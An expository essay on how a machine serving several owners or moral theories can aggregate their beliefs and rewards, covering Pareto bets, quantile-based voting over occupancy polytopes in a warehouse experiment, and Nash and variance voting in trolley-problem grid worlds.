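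The experiment used a simulated frozen lake, a grid on which the machine moves one cell at a time. Owner 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. Owner 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 0.2 probability of failing and taking the machine to a different neighbouring cell. Desai and colleagues computed the policy with an approximate planning method that used 331 sample values for the machine's beliefs.

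When every move succeeded, the machine first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied owner 2's weight relative to owner 1's by 0.8. After eight successes, that weight had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value, and at the ninth frame the machine turned towards goal 1. When the ice really was slippery, the first move happened to fail. Owner 1 had considered this impossible, so owner 1's weight fell to zero and the machine went to goal 2.

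Complete certainty is therefore dangerous for an owner. If owner 1 had allowed for a 1% chance of slipping on each move, the first slip would have cut its relative weight to a twentieth of its previous value, and about 14 successes in a row would have restored it.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing owner would expect at each step, averaging 100 simulated runs each time. On the firm ice, owner 2 thought the machine had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until it turned away at the ninth frame. Owner 2 still believed the ice was slippery, so it thought it had lost the machine because of eight lucky successes. An owner in that position has a reason to break the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the scheme depends on the owners' willingness to honour the contract after the machine has settled their bets.

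The machine planned with two models that it had from the start. It did not learn by trial and error, despite the method's name, and one of the paper's reviewers objected to this. The experiment shows what the theorem implies in a simple case, but it does not show whether a machine could find out two real people's beliefs.

### Starting weights and honest reports

Pareto optimality does not determine the starting weights, so someone has to set their ratio. Critch points out that a machine that serves owner 1 and ignores owner 2 is Pareto optimal too. Updating the weights needs no interpersonal comparison, because probabilities have no units. If owner 2's rewards were three times as large, dividing owner 2's starting weight by three would leave the policy the same, and X would still multiply the ratio of the weights by nine.

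Critch leaves this to bargaining, for instance by maximizing the Nash product, which depends on what each owner would get without an agreement. Suppose that without one, the owners would use separate machines, which would give owner 1 a return of 5 and owner 2 a return of 2. Owner 2 would refuse a machine that always follows P1, and owner 1 would refuse one that always follows P3, but both would accept the bet on the signal.

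The owners may also lie about their beliefs. In comments published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer hoped that the rule would discourage this, since an owner gains weight by predicting well. The cake example shows that the rule can instead encourage lying. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and relies on what the owners report. Alice is 90% sure of red but says 50%, while Bob reports honestly. If the cake looks red, the weights are 5 to 1 in her favour and she still gets all of it. If it looks green, they are 5 to 9, and the robot splits the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. Her expected return rises from 27 to 29, and Bob's falls to 18. If Bob also says 50%, the weights stay equal and each gets 20. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each owner does better by lying whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both were honest.

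Critch's theorem excludes lies about beliefs by assuming that the owners know each other's beliefs, and Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems. A different reviewer objected that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else. This objection is harder to answer with a better mechanism.

### Spurious unanimity

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, the philosopher Philippe Mongin (2015) questions whether agreement of this kind should count for anything. He describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect a large influx of goods and people to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest expect only a little more convenience, and want the bridge because they think that way of life is safe. Mongin calls their unanimity spurious and argues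 that it gives an international organization no reason to pay for the bridge.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Although they cannot both be right, each is at least 85% sure of winning, so each expects to gain at least 0.1 from the duel.

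The bet on the cake has the same structure. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates such bets from ordinary trade. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone prefers it under their own beliefs and would also prefer it under some single set of shared beliefs. Swapping apples for oranges passes, because tastes can differ without anyone being mistaken.

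The bet in the four-policy example fails because no shared probability for X would make both owners like it at least as much as P2. Owner 1 would need the probability to be at least 3/7, and owner 2 would need it to be at most 2/5. If X is as likely as Y, the bet's true expected returns are 6.5 for owner 1 and 3.5 for owner 2. These are the same as under a random priority order, and a lottery between P1 and P2 can give both owners more.

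One reply is that the owners have consented. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle, which concerns what an observer should judge better, from the democratic principle that people's unanimous decisions should take effect. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler likewise claim only that the gentlemen's agreement cannot justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't happen. Two owners may therefore be entitled to gamble with their own shares of a machine. This defence is weaker when the machine also affects people who never agreed to the bet. Critch does not present the theorem as advice, and told Filan that it is "simultaneously a negative result", because the behaviour it describes can turn out badly.

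Rejecting these bets does mean giving up part of the Pareto principle, but keeping all of it also creates a problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts how Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in the 1990s showed that a planner who maximizes expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must follow a dictator if people's beliefs differ. Critch's machine avoids having a dictator only because it does not keep its beliefs separate from its goals. When the cake looks red, the machine raises its estimate that Alice is right about the world and, by the same amount, the importance it gives to pleasing her. Critch concedes that philosophers often think this confuses facts with values.

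Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by requiring the planner to respect unanimity only between options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the planner's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, a robot built this way would give red a probability of 0.5 and split the cake whatever its colour. On the frozen lake, it would still come to give more weight to the beliefs of the owner who predicted the ice better, but not to that owner's goal. This seems a better design for a public system, though its designers would have to choose weights for the owners' beliefs as well as for their returns.

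Averaging beliefs can also go wrong when people have private information. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and each then says that the two balls were probably different colours. Only someone who drew a white ball would say this, so anyone who hears both should conclude that the balls were the same colour. Averaging the two opinions would still lead to the conclusion that the colours probably differed. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the restricted principle, which can require a planner to follow a shared preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know. If the owners disagree because of such private information, the machine should help them share it before they bet.

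## Voting over policies by rank: the warehouse experiment

An agent's ranking of policies does not depend on the units of its rewards, so a group can vote on policies without first finding an exchange rate between those units. Under the Borda count, each agent gives a policy one point for every policy it ranks lower. In the four-policy example, agent 1 gives 3 points to P1, 2 to P2, 1 to P4 and none to P3. Agent 2 gives 3 to P3, 2 to P2, 1 to P4 and none to P1. P2 wins with 4 points, against 3 each for P1 and P3 and 2 for P4.

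Without P4, which P2 dominates, P2 would no longer win outright, because the other three policies would tie with 2 points each. If a policy with returns of 9 and 0.5 replaced P4, P1 would win. The result can change in these ways because the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

A machine with six actions in each of 243 states has about 10^189 policies to rank, not counting those that randomize. Alamdari and colleagues avoid listing them by treating the set of all policies as a solid shape and using volume to measure how highly an agent ranks each one.

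### The occupancy polytope

Over a long run, a machine spends some share d(s, a) of its time in state s taking action a. With 243 states and six actions, each policy gives 1,458 of these shares, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. No coordinate can be negative, the coordinates add up to 1, and the machine must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The points that meet these conditions form the state-action occupancy polytope, a solid with flat faces. *Policy Aggregation* took the construction from earlier work such as *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021). We can recover a policy from a point by dividing each d(s, a) by the total share of time spent in s, which gives the probability of taking a there.

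An agent's average return is the sum of d(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, so the policies that give the agent the same return lie on a flat slice through the polytope. The agent's quantile for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume on the policy's slice or on the worse side of it, which is the probability that a policy drawn at random from the polytope would be no better for that agent. Replacing the agent's reward R with aR + b changes the return for each slice but not the slices themselves, so every quantile stays the same.

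The simplest polytope for the four-policy example comes from a machine with a single state and four actions, P1 to P4. It is a tetrahedron whose points are the lotteries over the four policies. P2's quantile is 54% for agent 1 and 73% for agent 2, although both agents rank P2 second. The quantiles differ because P2's return is 3/7 of the way from worst to best for agent 1 and 3/5 of the way for agent 2.

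### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that any x% of the agents should be able to veto x% of the options. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) states the condition for a finite list. A coalition blocks an option if all its members prefer every option in some other set to it, and the coalition's share of the agents and the set's share of the list add up to more than 1. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no coalition blocks.

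In the four-policy example, each agent is half of the group, so it can block a policy if it prefers the other three. Agent 1 blocks P3 and agent 2 blocks P1. Together they block P4, because both prefer P2. Only P2 remains. Removing P4 before starting gives the same result, so the veto core does better than the Borda count here.

Alamdari and colleagues apply the same idea to the polytope, using shares of volume instead of shares of a list. In their algorithm, which they adapted from work on training shared prediction models, the n agents take turns, each cutting off the part of the remaining polytope that it likes least. Each cut removes just under 1/n of the original volume, so some of the polytope is always left at the end.

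No coalition can block a policy that survives this procedure. Suppose three of five agents all preferred some region covering more than 40% of the polytope to the surviving policy. None of the three would have cut into that region, since each cuts away worse policies before better ones. Their cuts would take up almost 60% of the polytope and the region would take up more than 40%, which is more than the whole. (A small tolerance in the definition of blocking makes up for the cuts being slightly less than 1/n.)

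*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) lists other uses of the proportional veto core, including siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. But the core gives a single agent little protection in a large group. In a group of ten, for example, an agent alone can only rule out policies below its own 10% quantile.

### A policy above everyone's 37% quantile

The max-quantile rule selects the policy whose lowest quantile across all agents is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this lowest quantile is at least 1/e, about 37%, no matter how many agents there are or how much they disagree.

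The proof uses the polytope's centroid, which is the average of all its points. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. In d dimensions, the exact minimum is (d/(d + 1))^d, which is 1/2 for a line and 4/9 for a triangle, and falls towards 1/e as d grows. The policies that an agent likes exactly as much as the centroid form a flat cut through it, so at least 1/e of the polytope is no better than the centroid for that agent. The centroid does not depend on anyone's rewards, so this is true for every agent at once.

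No higher guarantee is possible. Suppose a machine has one state and as many actions as there are agents, and each agent objects to a different action and is indifferent among the rest. With six agents, any policy takes some action at least a sixth of the time. The agent who objects to that action would do no better under policies that take it at least that often, and these make up at most (5/6)^5, or 40%, of the polytope. With more agents, the limit falls towards 1/e. (The example printed in *Policy Aggregation* has each agent want one action instead of objecting to one. It does not establish the limit, because with many agents the equal lottery then has a quantile of about 63% for everyone. Reversing the rewards repairs the argument.)

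The centroid is useful for proving the guarantee, but it is a poor policy because it doesn't depend on the agents' preferences. In the four-policy example, the centroid chooses each policy with probability 1/4. Its expected returns are 6 and 3.5, and P2 dominates it. To find the best policy, the algorithm guesses a value of q and calculates the return each agent needs to reach quantile q. It then uses linear programming, which is fast, to check whether any policy gives every agent at least that return. If one does, the algorithm raises q, and otherwise it lowers q. For the four policies, the best policy is to follow P2 with a probability of about 93% and P1 otherwise, which puts both agents at about their 64% quantile.

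Quantile fairness comes from work on dividing indivisible items. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023) has each agent compare its bundle with a random one. Its guarantee was 1/(2e), about 18%, and depended on the Erdős Matching Conjecture, an open problem about families of sets. Alamdari and colleagues could therefore describe their own guarantee as twice as good and free of unproved assumptions.

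The first advantage has since disappeared. *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, 2026) raised the guarantee for items to 1/e, assuming a stronger form of the conjecture. It also proved a guarantee that doesn't depend on any conjecture, but that guarantee compares an agent's bundle with a much smaller random one. *A Proof of the Erdős Matching Conjecture for Large Matchings* (Chi, Sun and Wang, 2026) proved part of the conjecture, but for a different range of cases from the one that item division needs.

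### Approval voting and the Borda count

In approval voting over the polytope, an agent approves of every policy above some quantile α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. If α is at most 1/e, some policy has every agent's approval, and the max-quantile algorithm finds one quickly. Finding the winner becomes much harder as α rises towards 1.

When α is 1, each agent approves only of its best possible policies. Alamdari and colleagues show that finding the winner is then NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. One hard case is a network in which each node is an agent and each link is a state. In each state, the machine must pick one of the two agents that the link joins, and an agent is fully satisfied only if the machine picks it at every one of its links. Two linked agents cannot both be fully satisfied,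 so the policy that fully satisfies the most agents gives the largest set of nodes with no links among them. Finding that set is a classic NP-hard problem. Even a fast method that guaranteed noticeably more than 1/√n of the maximum number of approvals, for n agents, would solve those other problems too.

Approval voting is still NP-hard for any α above 7/8. The proof gives each agent a return equal to the sum of two probabilities that the machine can set freely. This sum is 1.5 or less for 7/8 of the policies, so an agent that approves only policies above that level needs both probabilities to be more than 1/2. We can then round each probability to a yes or no, which turns the vote into an NP-hard logic problem. The two results leave open how hard approval voting is for α between 1/e and 7/8.

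The Borda score of a policy becomes the sum of the agents' quantiles for it. Nobody has shown how hard this sum is to maximize, though the authors suspect it is NP-hard. A policy that gives every agent a quantile of at least q scores at least q times the maximum, because no agent can contribute more than 1. Commercial software solves both voting problems at the experiment's size.

Replacing returns with ranks leaves open how much a majority should count, and different rules can select very different policies from the same quantiles. Suppose nine agents share one reward function and a tenth has exactly opposite interests, so that whenever the nine are at quantile F, the tenth is at 1 − F. The max-quantile rule puts everyone at 50%, as if there were only two agents. The veto core puts the nine at 90% and the tenth at 10%, in proportion to their numbers. The Borda count gives the nine their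 favourite policy and the tenth its worst.

### Five warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules, apart from the veto core, on a simulated inspection problem. Each of five warehouses is normal, at risk or in the middle of an incident, which gives 3^5 = 243 states. At each step, the machine can inspect one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or inspect none. A warehouse that is not inspected moves one stage closer to an incident with a fixed probability between 0.5 and 0.8 per step.

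Each agent cares about certain warehouses and loses 100 to 250 units at every step in which one of them has an incident the machine is not attending to. Every agent also loses one unit per inspection. The researchers multiplied each agent's incident penalties by a random scale. The scales ran from 0.25 to 5 with five agents, so one agent's penalties could be up to 20 times as large as another's for the same incident, and from 0.25 to 10 with ten agents, which raised the maximum to 40 times.

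The experiment used the returns of 500,000 random policies to estimate each agent's quantiles. To judge the outcomes, each agent's return was normalized so that 0 was the worst that any policy could give it and 1 was the best. The Gini index measures inequality among these normalized returns and is 0 when they are all equal. The geometric mean is close to 0 if any agent gets almost nothing. The table shows averages over ten random versions of the problem. In the five-agent case, each agent cares about a different warehouse, while in the ten-agent case, each cares about a random selection of warehouses.

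| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Geometric mean, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Geometric mean, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Leximin | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 80% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

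With five agents, maximizing the sum of returns almost neglected one of them, while max-quantile treated them nearly equally. Leximin, which helps whoever has the lowest return, did badly for a related reason. An agent with a large penalty scale has numerically low returns, so leximin keeps inspecting that agent's warehouse.

With ten agents, max-quantile again gave the most equal outcome, but its geometric mean was slightly lower than those of the Borda count and both approval rules. That difference is not much larger than the uncertainty in the averages. When each agent approved only of its best policies, the winning policy was ideal for one agent but served almost none of the others.

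Each rule took less than ten minutes to run, and sampling the random policies took up to two hours, so voting over a polytope is practical for a few hundred states. The authors think scaling beyond thousands of agents, states or actions will require better algorithms.

The comparison with the sum is less informative than it looks, because Alamdari and colleagues chose the penalty scales at random and then judged the results by a measure that removes them. A rule that depends on the scales was bound to do badly. If an incident at one warehouse really were 20 times as harmful, for example because that warehouse stored a city's food, using the sum would rightly protect it first. The experiment shows that the sum is a bad rule when the scales are meaningless, which is the situation the researchers set out to address.

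A more demanding test would include rules that use normalized returns, such as one that maximizes the lowest of them. That rule directly favors the equality that the Gini index measures, and it doesn't require volumes or random sampling. Because the table omits it, we can't tell whether the good results come from ranking or just from removing the arbitrary scales.

The estimated quantiles may also be unreliable for the best policies. Random policies in a polytope with this many dimensions tend to have similar returns, so an optimized policy could easily beat all 500,000 in the sample. Its estimated quantile would then depend mostly on the curve fitted to the sample.

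### What equal quantiles leave out

These rules pass the formal test for avoiding interpersonal comparisons, since rescaling any agent's rewards does not change the result. But the max-quantile rule still compares agents. It is maximin with quantiles in place of returns, so it always treats agent 1 at its 60% quantile as worse off than agent 2 at its 65% quantile. The Borda count sums quantiles instead of returns, so it treats a ten-point rise in quantile as equally important for every agent.

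Nothing in the agents' behaviour supports these equations. Suppose agent 1 would lose its home under a bad policy, while agent 2 would have to walk a little further to the bus. Both have the same influence, because each agent's quantiles run from 0 to 100%. *Policy Aggregation* leaves out agents who are indifferent between all policies but counts all others equally, so a difference too small for an agent to notice can raise its influence from nothing to an equal share.

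One can defend equal quantiles as fair without making any claim about welfare, just as one can defend one person, one vote without claiming that it measures how much each voter cares. This defence is reasonable, especially when nobody trusts any measure of the agents' stakes. But it replaces the interpersonal comparison with a decision to count each agent's ranking equally, and people who know that the stakes differ may reject that decision.

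Alamdari and colleagues also use normalized returns to break ties. Many policies may be equally good by the voting rule, and among these they choose one with the highest sum of the agents' returns, each normalized to run from 0 to 1. This guarantees a Pareto-optimal result. The tie-break matters little when the rule leaves only a small region of the polytope, but it can matter a great deal for approval voting. If α is low enough for some policies to have everyone's approval, the choice among those policies depends only on the sum.

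### How the description changes the volume

Volume depends on how an engineer describes the problem. Suppose the machine in the four-policy example has two buttons that both carry out P1. The agents' options are the same, but a random policy now follows P1 more often. Agent 1's quantile for P2 falls from 54% to 26%, and agent 2's rises from 73% to 89%. The max-quantile rule now has to favour agent 1 to bring the two agents level.

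| Actions available | Probability of P1 | Probability of P2 | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3, P4 | 7% | 93% | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| P1, P2, P3 | 8% | 92% | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| P1 twice, P2, P3, P4 | 27% | 73% | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Removing P4 barely changes the result of the max-quantile rule, so in this case the rule is much more stable than the Borda count over a list. But adding a button that does nothing new changes the result a lot. Redundant options can also change the result of the veto core over a list. If the list contains four copies of P1, agent 1 prefers four of the seven options to P2 and can block P2 without other agents, and only the copies of P1 remain.

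*k-Approval Veto* weights each option by how many agents place it among their top k. When k is 2, the four copies of P1 together have half the total weight, which is not enough for agent 1 to block P2. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core*, a rule of this kind gives majorities more power when k is small and minorities more protection when k is large, so someone still has to choose k.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with *Policy Aggregation*, discusses this problem. It studies groups that want to agree on a written statement, with a language model supplying the candidates. Its version of the veto core measures a set of statements by how likely the model is to produce one of them. The paper calls the model's distribution over statements a yardstick for how much influence each coalition deserves, and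 says that the voters have to find this distribution broadly acceptable.

The weighting sometimes favours a minority. Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the rest of the time. Neutral summaries then make up nearly all of the distribution, so even a small minority can block the insults.

A uniform distribution can also fail badly. In another of their examples, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, 99 voters like only 0, and one likes only 1. A single point has no length, so a rule based on length may ignore the only two options that anyone wants. This extreme case doesn't arise with policies in an occupancy polytope, because an agent likes policies close to its favourite almost as much as the favourite itself.

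Chooi and colleagues suggest scaling every voter's utilities to the same total, then giving more weight to options that give voters more utility. This would solve the problem of the two points, but it brings back a sum of normalized utilities, and therefore a comparison between agents.

They also give a simpler way to find a policy close to the veto core. It draws a random sample of options, then has randomly picked voters each delete their least favourite remaining option until one is left. The sample size depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of voters. They ran tests on six political topics, each with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements, and gave every rule only 20 of each. A closely related veto rule almost always chose a statement in the core of the full set, and the Borda count came second. On abortion, choosing the statement with the most first places did worse than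 choosing at random.

### Adding a line between acceptable and unacceptable

A ranking does not show whether an agent finds its second choice excellent or intolerable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) gives an example in which nobody approves of one option, and all voters but one approve of each of the others. The proportional veto core selects only the option that nobody approves of, because each of the others is some voter's worst. The paper's own rules use voters' approvals as well as their rankings, and may select nothing if no option is acceptable enough.

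Applied to policies, this would let agent 1 say that losing its home is unacceptable and let agent 2 approve of every bus route. It would also give agents a new way to exaggerate by disapproving of everything except their favourite. The paper assumes that voters are honest and leaves incentives for later work.

Alamdari and colleagues expect that agents could gain by misreporting their preferences under any reasonable rule of this kind, as voters can in ordinary elections. They add that lying would be difficult if the machine learned rewards from behaviour, since an agent would have to act as if its false preferences were real.

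Other recent work on similar problems uses returns directly. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe the effects of an AI model as a point in a polytope and choose the point with the highest weighted sum of utilities. The weights must come from outside the method. They also study a rule that settles each decision by a separate vote. Agents gain nothing by lying under this rule, because each one only says which of two actions it prefers. However, the votes don't record whether one decision matters far more to an agent than another.

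*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing a statement word by word as a Markov decision process. For randomized policies, it looks for a lottery that no coalition could improve on using its proportional share of the probability, such as a third of the probability for a third of the agents. Each agent compares only its own utilities, so the units of utility do not matter, although the zero points do. For deterministic policies, the paper maximizes the lowest utility, which requires utility levels to be comparable across agents.

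## Trolley problems in a grid world: voting budgets and normalization

Voting by rank ignores how much each agent gains or loses. A group could instead use the agents' returns but limit how much influence each agent gets from them. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried two ways of doing this with a simulated machine that can divert a runaway trolley. Either every party spends a fixed budget of votes, or the machine divides each party's returns by their typical spread before adding them up.

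The parties here are ethical theories. In the experiment, utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed, while deontology, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm that the machine causes by intervening. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, which is how strongly the machine's designer believes in it. The credences add up to 1.

### Theories in place of agents

The problem has the same form as choosing for several agents. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) treats each theory as an individual and its credence as that individual's weight. A credence can also stand for the share of a population that supports the theory. As with agents' rewards, nothing fixes how a unit of one theory's score compares with a unit of another's. One difference, which Ecoffet and Lehman point out, is that only one of the theories may turn out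 to be right, whereas the gains and losses in a group of agents are all real.

If the scores did share a scale, the machine could multiply each theory's reward by the credence in that theory and maximize the sum. Philosophers call this maximizing expected choice-worthiness. Suppose five people are on the main track and one is on the side track, and deontology gives diverting the trolley a score of −1. The machine then diverts it if the credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. A score of −10 would describe the same deontological theory but raise the threshold to 71%.

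### A budget of votes

Ecoffet and Lehman start from a principle they call proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the units of its rewards. To apply it, they give every theory the same voting budget, and votes use up that budget at the same rate for every theory. The machine then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

If budgets were scaled by credence, splitting a theory into versions could change which side wins. If a vote of size v uses v² of the budget, deontology, with a budget of 0.4, could cast a vote of √0.4, or 0.63, and would lose to utilitarianism, which could cast √0.6, or 0.77. But if deontology were divided into two versions that agree about trolleys, each with 20% credence, together they could cast 2√0.2, or 0.89, and would win.

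In Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network, which casts votes for it. At every step the network gives each action a number, positive for a vote in favour and negative for a vote against. The machine takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Each vote uses up budget equal to its absolute size, and the budget has to last until the end of the run. Each network learns by trial and error, against the other network, to vote in the way that earns its own theory the most reward. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither network could do better by changing only its own votes.

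### Three trolley problems

In each of several small grids, the trolley moves one cell at a time towards X people. The machine can reach a switch in time to divert the trolley, and in one version can also push a large man onto the track to stop it. The table gives each theory's score for the possible outcomes.

| Problem | Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert the trolley, harming 1 | −1 | −1 |
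| Classic | Do nothing, harming X | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the man, harming 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Divert the trolley, harming 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing, harming X | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Divert the trolley, harming 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Doomsday | Do nothing, harming X | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

During training, X, the number of people the trolley threatened, varied between 1 and 10. In the classic problem, Nash voting followed whichever theory had more credence, whether X was 2 or 10, because the networks had only one decision to vote on and used all their votes on it. When a run contained two trolley problems and the second X was still unknown, the networks saved votes if the first problem had low stakes, so the first choice depended somewhat on the first X.

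In the double problem, diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise when X is large and the credences are similar. Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor glitches. The theory with more credence can put its whole budget on its favourite action, and the other theory cannot stop this by voting against that action, for another, or both. Nash voting did sometimes compromise when the networks had trained without knowing which theory they would face. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that a network might learn to make the other theory run out of votes by creating emergencies for it.

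Using a lottery to pick which theory the agent follows would also give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, but holding a lottery at every step is dangerous. The agent would eventually follow a theory with 0.1% credence and do something that is catastrophic according to all the others.

### Variance voting

Both of Nash voting's failures come from tactics. A network may spend its whole budget on an action that its theory scores only slightly above another. Variance voting prevents this by calculating the votes directly from the returns. Let Q_i(s, a) be theory i's expected return if the machine takes action a in state s and follows its usual policy afterwards. With credences C_i, the machine takes the action with the highest total, over all theories, of

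C_i · (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

where μ_i(s) is the average of Q_i(s, a) over the k available actions, and

σ_i² = the average, over the states the machine visits, of (1/k) Σ_a (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s))²

(In practice, a tiny constant added to σ_i² prevents division by zero.)

Ecoffet and Lehman derive this formula from voting budgets. Suppose a theory's votes must be its returns, shifted and rescaled as (Q_i(s, a) − β)/α, and each vote uses up its square from the budget. Only α and β are left to choose. In each state, the β that uses the least budget is the average return μ_i(s). A smaller α gives larger votes, and the smallest α that a suitable budget allows is σ_i. The derivation assumes that the sequence of states is fixed.

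The machine also needs a different learning update. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow, but the best action for one theory may lose the next vote. The algorithm, Variance-SARSA, therefore moves Q_i(s, a) towards

W_i(s, a, s′) + γ_i Q_i(s′, a′)

where W_i is theory i's reward for the step, γ_i is its discount factor and a′ is the action that the machine actually takes next. One test showed why this matters. To push the large man, the machine first had to lie to a guard. With ordinary Q-learning, it often lied and then did not push him, which is worse for deontology than doing nothing and no better for utilitarianism. The utilitarian votes for lying had counted on a push that then lost the vote. With Variance-SARSA, this almost never happened.

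Variance voting took the stakes into account in the classic problem and chose the compromise in the double problem. We can approximate the result in the double problem by treating it as a single choice among three actions, with X equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. With equal credences, the machine diverts the trolley whenever X is above about 3.3. When X is 10, it does so for any credence in utilitarianism between about 14% and 80%.

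The researchers trained each variant once and, where training was unstable, picked the most representative plot by eye. The experiments illustrate well how the rules behave, but they provide little evidence about how well either rule would work in a realistic task.

### Why the variance is an average over states

If the machine instead calculated a separate σ for every trolley problem, the two utilitarian scores in the classic problem would still differ by X − 1, so their standard deviation would be (X − 1)/2. Dividing the scores by this σ gives a gap of 2, whatever X is. The deontological gap is also 2, so the theory with more credence would always win, just as under Nash voting.

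Averaging the variance over all values of X gives utilitarianism a single σ of about 2.6. Dividing utilitarianism's gap by this σ gives about 0.4 when X is 2 and 3.5 when X is 10. Saving two people by harming one therefore requires a credence in utilitarianism above 84%, but saving ten requires only 37%.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord) calls a method narrow if it rescales the scores separately for each decision, and broad if it uses one scale for all decisions. Narrow methods ignore stakes and can produce the same cycles as majority voting. With only two options, they give every theory's preferred option the same lead, so they amount to a majority vote weighted by credence.

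A broad method has to specify which decisions count, and how much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the probabilities that the decision-maker gave to facing each set of options before seeing any evidence, so the scale never changes. Ecoffet and Lehman use the states that the machine visits, which depend on its policy, and they constructed an example in which this dependence keeps the learning from ever settling. Two theories with equal credence disagree about which of two paths to take. Whichever path the machine takes, the theory that opposed it has the lower average variance there, so that theory's votes count for more and the machine switches to the other path. Taking each path half the time would be stable, but Variance-SARSA does not produce random policies.

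### A button that nobody would press

In the doomsday problem, both theories give pressing the extra button by far the lowest score, and the machine never presses it. But adding the button made variance voting much more likely to do nothing, the option that scores higher under deontology. The button increases the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, so utilitarian votes about the trolley shrink. By the same approximation as before, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save ten people rises from 37% to 78%. Nash voting gave the same result with and without the button.

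This violates independence, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. Deleting dominated actions before calculating the variance would solve this case. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that the action would no longer be dominated if a third theory, held with tiny credence, favored doomsday, so the problem would return.

The four-policy example shows the same effect with range normalization, which rescales each agent's returns to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Agent 1's returns run from 3 to 10 and agent 2's from 1 to 6, so normalizing is equivalent to using an exchange rate of 7/5, or 1.4, and P2 wins. Adding a policy P5 with returns of −10 and 0, which every other policy dominates, widens the ranges to 20 and 6. The exchange rate rises to 3.3, and P3 wins.

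| Policy | Returns | Normalized sum without P5 | Normalized sum with P5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (10, 1) | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| P2 | (6, 4) | **1.03** | 1.47 |
| P3 | (3, 6) | 1.00 | **1.65** |
| P4 | (5, 3) | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| P5 | (−10, 0) | – | 0.00 |

Agent 1 has much more to lose from P5 than agent 2 does, so its other losses count for less. Variance normalization makes the same switch, from an exchange rate of 1.41 to about 3.2.

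Agents can also exploit the rule by lying. If agent 1 claims that P2 is no better for it than P3, range normalization leaves P1 and P3 tied, and a coin toss between them gives agent 1 an average return of 6.5 instead of 6. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalization that avoids both dictatorship and dominated choices is vulnerable to lying and depends on irrelevant alternatives.

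### Arguments for range and for variance

Range normalization is the older idea. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan in 1951. Economists call the resulting rule relative utilitarianism. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) proved that this rule is the only one that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions when agents rank lotteries. The main change is to the independence condition, which now lets the group consider how strongly agents prefer one option to another.

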